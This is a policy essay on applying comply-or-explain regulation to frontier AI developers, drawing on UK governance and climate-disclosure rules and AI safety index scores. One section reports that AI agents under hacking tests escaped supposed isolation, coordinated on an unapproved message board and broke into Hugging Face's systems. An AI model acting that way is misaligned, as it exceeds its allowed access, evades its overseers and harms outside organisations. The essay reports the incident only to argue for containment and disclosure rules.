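Developers have already retreated from voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Between 2024 and 2026, the same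 four companies also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

A common code would make such retreats easier to spot. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had adapted to new evidence or lowered its standards. Under comply or explain, a company that departed from a practice it had followed the year before would have to identify the change and give a reason.

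Publishing departures could also encourage other companies to copy them. Several of the frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could allow standards to fall collectively. If the largest developer explained that it no longer used outside testers, its rivals could then give the same explanation.

Whether safety improves overall depends on how many developers adopt safety practices and how many drop them. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, six have signed a code and use outside testers. Of the other four, one uses outside testers and three do not, but the public doesn't know which. After the duty begins, two of the three start using outside testers and one signatory stops, so the number of developers using them rises from seven to eight. If three signatories had stopped instead, the total would have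 fallen to six, and the industry would be less safe even though the public had better information about it.

A statute could discourage exits by stating that an explanation under the code does not excuse a company from promises it has made elsewhere. A signatory that had told customers it used outside testers could then still face a deception claim if it secretly stopped. It could still withdraw the promise openly, as it can now.

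Lobbying may be a bigger problem than exits. A developer that departs from a provision it dislikes has to explain the departure repeatedly, but if it persuades the code's drafters to delete the provision, no developer has to explain again. Companies that talk about safety will not necessarily support a strict code. According to the Future of Life Institute, the safety reassurances that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give the public do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

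If a developer says that a practice is impractical, the code's drafters could sometimes point to a competitor that already follows it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive in charge of risk.

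Weakening the code would improve compliance figures, and the public might mistake that for progress. To prevent this, the code's drafters could publish their reasons for deleting a provision and require developers to keep reporting on the practice it covered for several years. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators the same between editions so readers can follow each company over time.

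The benefit of making companies explain themselves probably outweighs the risk that some will leave the code, because leading developers have dropped important promises even without a comply-or-explain rule to make doing so look respectable. This assumes the code stays demanding. If its drafters remove every provision that a large developer dislikes, non-signatories will report full compliance without changing anything.

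### Developers that declined the EU Code

The EU requires non-signatories to explain themselves to a regulator, so a change in their conduct would be useful evidence. The table compares the scores of non-signatories and signatories in the last two editions of the AI Safety Index.

| Developer | EU Code | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.31 | 2.28 |
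| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Mistral | Signed | Not scored | 0.33 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | Did not sign | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Meta was the only company to improve. It published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and how people might misuse its models, and its grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C-. Its grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing rose too. Its grade for current harms fell, though the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use to that area.

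Meta's improvement probably owes more to binding law than to its refusal to sign. The Future of Life Institute notes that five American developers, including Meta, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. California has required Meta to publish one since January 2026, regardless of whether it signed the EU Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also declined to sign the Code, scored lower than before, and the institute says neither has published a safety framework.

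xAI's score fell by nearly half, even though safety was the one chapter of the Code it had signed. The institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

The transparency index offers only slightly more support for the Code. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories, but without IBM the gap is about 4 points. The Code appeared halfway through the research, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet affected the scores. They did find one sign that it influenced what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the Code, to its framework. One of the people who led the index also helped write the Code.

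None of these scores can show whether enforcement has changed Meta's conduct, because the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine anyone. Later scores will be a better test of regulatory pressure, but less useful for judging public pressure, because a non-signatory explains itself to the AI Office in private.

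## Which safety practices should not be left to explanation

A developer that departs from a safety practice and honestly explains why tells the public about a danger without removing it. If Marrick's model can help someone make a biological weapon, knowing that a testing laboratory withdrew on 20 May does not protect the possible victims. They did not buy the model and have no vote at Marrick, and compensation would come too late for many of them.

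Shareholders under the UK rule are in a very different position. Aldermoor's shareholders chose to invest, they can sell or vote, and they can lose no more than the value of their shares. When Aldermoor explains why its chair is staying, it informs the people who bear the risk. Comply or explain is much harder to defend when the harm falls on strangers or when nobody can undo it. A safety code can still use it for some practices, but a legislature has to decide which ones a developer may skip by giving a reason.

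### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

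A published explanation would probably not have prevented this. Suppose a comply-or-explain code had recommended isolating models during hacking tests. If OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, it would have reported in good faith that it complied, and it would not have had to explain anything.

Even if OpenAI had known the isolation was weak and said so, Hugging Face could have done little. It could not have known that it would be the target, and it had no power to postpone another company's test. An outside expert who read a detailed description of the isolation might have spotted a flaw and warned OpenAI. But if developers reported only when they released a model, began using one widely in-house or ended a financial year, such a test might not have appeared in any report until months later.

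A binding rule might not have prevented the breach either, because OpenAI could have broken it without knowing. The rule would have been more useful if it had also required OpenAI to hire an outsider to look for ways out of the test environment before putting the agents in it. The incident supports checking a practice more strongly than it supports punishing departures from it, but only a binding rule can force a reluctant developer to accept the check.

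### The risk of fixing the wrong practice

A binding rule can also do damage if lawmakers write it before anyone knows what works. Developers would have to spend money on an inferior practice, and a company that found a better one would break the law by switching to it. Under comply or explain, that company could switch immediately and publicly explain why. How much this matters depends on the practice.

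The security of model weights is a strong candidate for a binding rule. A developer cannot recall stolen weights any more than published ones. Public explanations for weak security also work badly, because the developer would have to put most of its reasons in the confidential annex, where customers and investors could not judge them.

If a statute on weight security required a particular method of encryption, developers might have to keep using that method after attackers had learned to get around it. A rule that instead required developers to protect against specified kinds of attacker, and to have outside specialists test their security regularly, would leave them free to change their methods.

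The case for requiring a particular format for risk reports is much weaker. If one developer arranges its findings by type of danger and another by stage of testing, readers need more time to compare them, but the second developer can change its format next year. Nobody yet knows which format is most useful, and a compulsory template might feature most prominently a test that every new model soon passes.

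The illustrative figures below compare the two practices. In each case, two of ten developers would depart from the practice if the law let them explain instead.

| | Weight security | Report template |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of a binding rule | $20 million per developer, or $200 million in total | $500,000 per developer, or $5 million in total |
| Expected annual harm from the two departures | $500 million, because each adds a 1-in-200 chance of a theft that does $50 billion of damage | $1 million of readers' time |
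| Is a binding rule worth its cost? | Yes, if the chance that it requires something effective is above 40% | No, even if the template is perfect |

The 40% threshold is the $200 million cost divided by the $500 million of harm that an effective rule would prevent. The true threshold could be higher, because an ineffective rule might take security staff away from better work. Lawmakers can accept a substantial risk of choosing an imperfect rule when the possible harm is this large, but they have no reason to accept that risk for something as minor as a template.

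### Principles or specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* offers a way to decide how detailed a requirement should be. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when a regulator is unsure which conduct would achieve its aim. The framework separates the question of how specific a requirement should be, at most, from the question of who should specify it. The answers can differ between practices and change over time.

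For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting mainly with mandatory principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and quickly building up regulators' expertise. Some requirements could be specific from the start, and more should probably become so later. This advice depends on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
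- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

If these assumptions are wrong, more specific rules may be better. The assumptions seem to fit risk reports well. They fit the security of model weights less well, because companies and governments have been protecting valuable data for decades, and a regulator could borrow expertise from national security agencies. The law could therefore be more specific about weights from the start, for example by naming the kinds of attack a developer must be able to resist.

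How specific a requirement is does not determine whether it is binding. A legislature can make a broad principle such as "protect the weights against theft" compulsory, and a code can let developers depart from a specific rule such as "give testers twenty business days". The framework deals with the wording of mandatory requirements, so it cannot settle which practices a developer may skip if it explains why. The severity of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the people at risk can protect themselves are better guides.

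### A binding core and an explainable remainder

The table applies both sets of considerations to a possible AI code. The division is illustrative.

| Subject | Binding core | Explainable remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights against theft and have outsiders test the protection | Which technical controls to use |
| Hacking tests | Keep models under test out of other people's systems | How to isolate and monitor the models |
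| Biological weapons | Complete an outside test before release, unless the regulator grants a waiver | The testers' twenty business days |
| Serious incidents | Tell the regulator and the affected organisations by a fixed deadline | The form of any later public account |
| Risk reports | Publish a truthful report when releasing a model | The layout and order of the report |
| Board oversight | Have a named director sign the report | Whether to have a separate safety committee |

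The duty to tell affected organisations belongs in the core because some victims of the 2026 break-ins never noticed them. An organisation cannot change its passwords or check what an intruder took until it knows about the intrusion. Even an honest explanation for not telling it would leave the organisation exposed.

Under these rules, Marrick could still explain why its cyber testers had eight days instead of twenty. But the laboratory's withdrawal alone would not allow Marrick to release its model without the outside biology test. It would have to wait until August for a replacement laboratory or ask the regulator for a waiver. The regulator might allow a June release if Marrick switched off advanced biology for every customer until the test was complete.

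A waiver, unlike an explanation, requires the regulator's agreement before the developer acts. This protects outsiders better, but a slow regulator could hold up a safe model for months, and if only two or three laboratories can run the test, they could charge very high prices. A deadline of perhaps fifteen business days for the regulator's decision would help with the delay. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer should not get automatic permission, because a busy office would then approve dangerous releases by accident.

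Explaining a choice should also not excuse a developer that breaches the core requirements. Developers would be free to choose their methods, but not to accept a serious danger on other people's behalf. If a developer rejects a recommended security control, explains why, and then has its model weights stolen because its alternative was plainly inadequate, the regulator could still fine it.

### How UK climate reporting stayed explainable

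Britain's climate reporting rules show how hard it can be to turn an explainable practice into a binding one. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators set up in 2015, recommended eleven disclosures about how climate change affects a company. In December 2020, the FCA's *PS20/17* required companies with a premium listing, then the stricter of two kinds of London listing, to state whether their disclosures were consistent with the recommendations and, if not, explain why. The rule applied to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2021, and the FCA extended it to standard listings a year later.

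The FCA's guidance said it would ordinarily expect companies to comply, except where they had temporary difficulty obtaining data or building models. Even then, it ordinarily expected them to make seven of the eleven disclosures, including all those on governance and risk management. The FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022) examined 171 companies' first reports and found that 81% claimed to have made all seven. Across all eleven, companies most often claimed to have made the disclosures about management and the board (98%) and least often the analysis of how they would fare under different climate scenarios (76%).

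These were the companies' own claims, and the FCA found that some of the disclosures behind them had very little content. It also compared reports from a sample of 31 companies with their reports from the previous year and found significantly more disclosures that were at least partly consistent with the recommendations. This encouraged the FCA to suggest consulting on mandatory disclosure once new international standards were ready.

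Parliament had meanwhile made the law on climate disclosure stricter in one respect. Under *The Companies (Strategic Report) (Climate-related Financial Disclosure) Regulations 2022* (2022), the annual statements of companies above certain thresholds, including large private ones, "must contain" climate disclosures. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's summary, *The Companies (Strategic Report) (Climate-related Financial Disclosure) Regulations 2022* (2022), a company may still omit climate risks that it believes are irrelevant to its activities if it gives a clear and reasoned explanation. By that summary, expense alone would not justify an omission. Lawmakers can therefore tighten comply or explain by limiting which reasons count.

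In January 2026, the FCA's consultation paper *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards* proposed the final step for listed companies, which was to make most climate disclosures mandatory under new UK standards because reporting had consistently improved. It made an exception for Scope 3 emissions, the greenhouse gases that a company's suppliers and customers produce, because companies struggle to get reliable data from other businesses.

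The FCA abandoned that step on 30 September. Under *PS26/19* (2026), companies may comply or explain for all of the new standards. The rules apply to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027.

| Item | January proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Climate disclosures, except Scope 3 | Mandatory | Comply or explain |
| Scope 3 emissions | Comply or explain | Comply or explain, with an optional one-year delay |
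| Other sustainability matters, such as water and working conditions | Comply or explain | Comply or explain, with an optional two-year delay |
| Whether the company has published a plan for moving to a low-emissions economy | Must say, and give a reason if it has not | The same for most companies |
| Whether an outsider has checked the disclosures | Must say, but need not give a reason if nobody has | The same |
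| Foreign companies with a secondary listing | Refer readers to the rules they follow at home | Comply or explain against the UK standards |

Under the UK's new sustainability standards, listed companies must disclose simple facts, such as whether they have published a plan or had their figures checked, but they don't have to do either. They can leave out any other disclosure if they explain why. A separate rule does more to limit what they can leave out. Davis Polk's *UK Listed Companies To Report Under New Sustainability Standards From 2027* (2026) points out that companies must still disclose their principal risks. If climate change is one of them, they must disclose it even if they have explained a gap under the new standards.

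The final rules are stricter than the old ones in some ways. They cover much more than climate, and the FCA says a generic statement that data is unavailable will generally not be enough. But according to Davis Polk, companies no longer have to commit to a date for full compliance, which the TCFD rule required, so readers will lose one of the easiest promises to check.

The FCA did not make the disclosures mandatory, despite high compliance. According to Cyprus Mail's *Britain’s financial regulator scales back corporate climate rules* (2026), the FCA had found that 92% of FTSE 350 companies complied with the TCFD recommendations in their 2025 reports. The decisive objections concerned smaller companies, which that figure leaves out. Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) puts the number of companies in scope at around 570, so at least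 220 are outside the FTSE 350. It quotes feedback to the FCA that full disclosure "is not yet feasible for certain smaller issuers", which led the FCA to conclude that a mandatory rule might burden small companies disproportionately.

The FCA rejected the option of exempting small companies and binding the rest because a company's exposure to climate change depends on its business rather than its size, according to Mondaq's *The UK Sustainability Reporting Standards*. It was also worried about London's ability to compete for listings. Two of its advisory panels had warned that the proposals would make London's main market "an outlier". At the time, the European Union was cutting back its sustainability rules and the United States was withdrawing its climate rules.

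### What should make an AI provision binding

An AI statute could specify in advance when a provision that developers may depart from with an explanation becomes binding. Near-universal adoption is an obvious trigger, because it shows that the practice is feasible and that a binding rule would add little burden for most developers. The one developer that has not adopted the practice may also be the most dangerous. But the regulator should count only adoption that an outsider has checked, since the climate review found companies claiming disclosures that barely existed.

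The objection about small companies would be weaker in AI, where the revenue or spending threshold already excludes them, but the objection about competitiveness would be stronger. Developers would argue that a binding rule helps foreign rivals, and a government that wants to attract AI investment might agree even if nine in ten developers already followed the practice.

A fixed percentage would also be easy to manipulate in such a small industry. If a provision became binding once nine of ten developers had adopted it, two companies could prevent this by jointly departing from it. High adoption should therefore start a public review, and the regulator should have to publish its reasons if it decides to keep the provision comply-or-explain.

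Repeated weak explanations are a second possible trigger for making a provision binding. If Marrick skipped the test for three releases in a row and each time cited the lack of a laboratory, the regulator could reasonably conclude that flexibility was only helping it to avoid the test. The regulator would need to separate weak explanations from good objections to the provision itself. Good objections are a reason to rewrite the provision, because making it binding would write the wrong practice into law.

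The regulator should be able to act faster after a serious incident. If it had evidence that a departure from a provision had contributed to severe harm, or nearly done so, it could make that provision binding for six months. It would use that time to investigate and consult before deciding whether to make the rule permanent. Without a time limit, a rule written in the weeks after an accident could stay in force after the evidence no longer supported it.

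The July breach might have justified a temporary rule on isolating hacking tests, even though it was not clear that OpenAI had knowingly departed from any recommended practice. If the regulator could make such rules only after a developer declared a departure, it could not have responded to the breach. The regulator should also be able to act when serious harm occurs even though developers report following a provision, because the provision may be inadequate.

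### Whether an interim duty delays binding law

Some critics of comply or explain would not want to wait for triggers. A comply-or-explain duty lets a legislature claim that it has dealt with a problem. Companies can then use the results to oppose a stronger law, saying that it is unnecessary if most of them comply or impractical if many do not.

When the FCA consulted on its climate rule in March 2020, the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, a group that developed climate reporting standards, warned that comply or explain would not produce a timely and adequate response. Almost six years after the FCA introduced the rule, listed companies could still explain instead of disclosing. Responding to the 2026 consultation, the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, objected to leaving wider sustainability reporting on a comply-or-explain basis indefinitely. According to Davis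 Polk, the FCA has no current plans to remove the option to explain.

This does not prove that the interim rule caused the delay. Companies that objected to the cost of mandatory reporting in 2026 would probably have objected in 2020 too, and the FCA might then have introduced no rule at all. Parliament still passed its own climate duty within about a year of the first financial years the listing rule covered. Companies also gained experience that made mandatory reporting more practical, though the FCA did not take advantage of it.

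A six-year delay would still be far more serious in AI, where a developer can release several models in one year. The legislature should therefore enact the binding core in the same statute as the comply-or-explain duty, without waiting for developers' explanations. It could also set a date, perhaps two years after the first reports, by which the regulator must decide whether to make each remaining provision binding, keep it comply-or-explain, or drop it. If lawmakers have the votes for only one part, they should pass the core, because protecting model weights and the duty to warn victims do not depend on anyone reading a developer's reasons.
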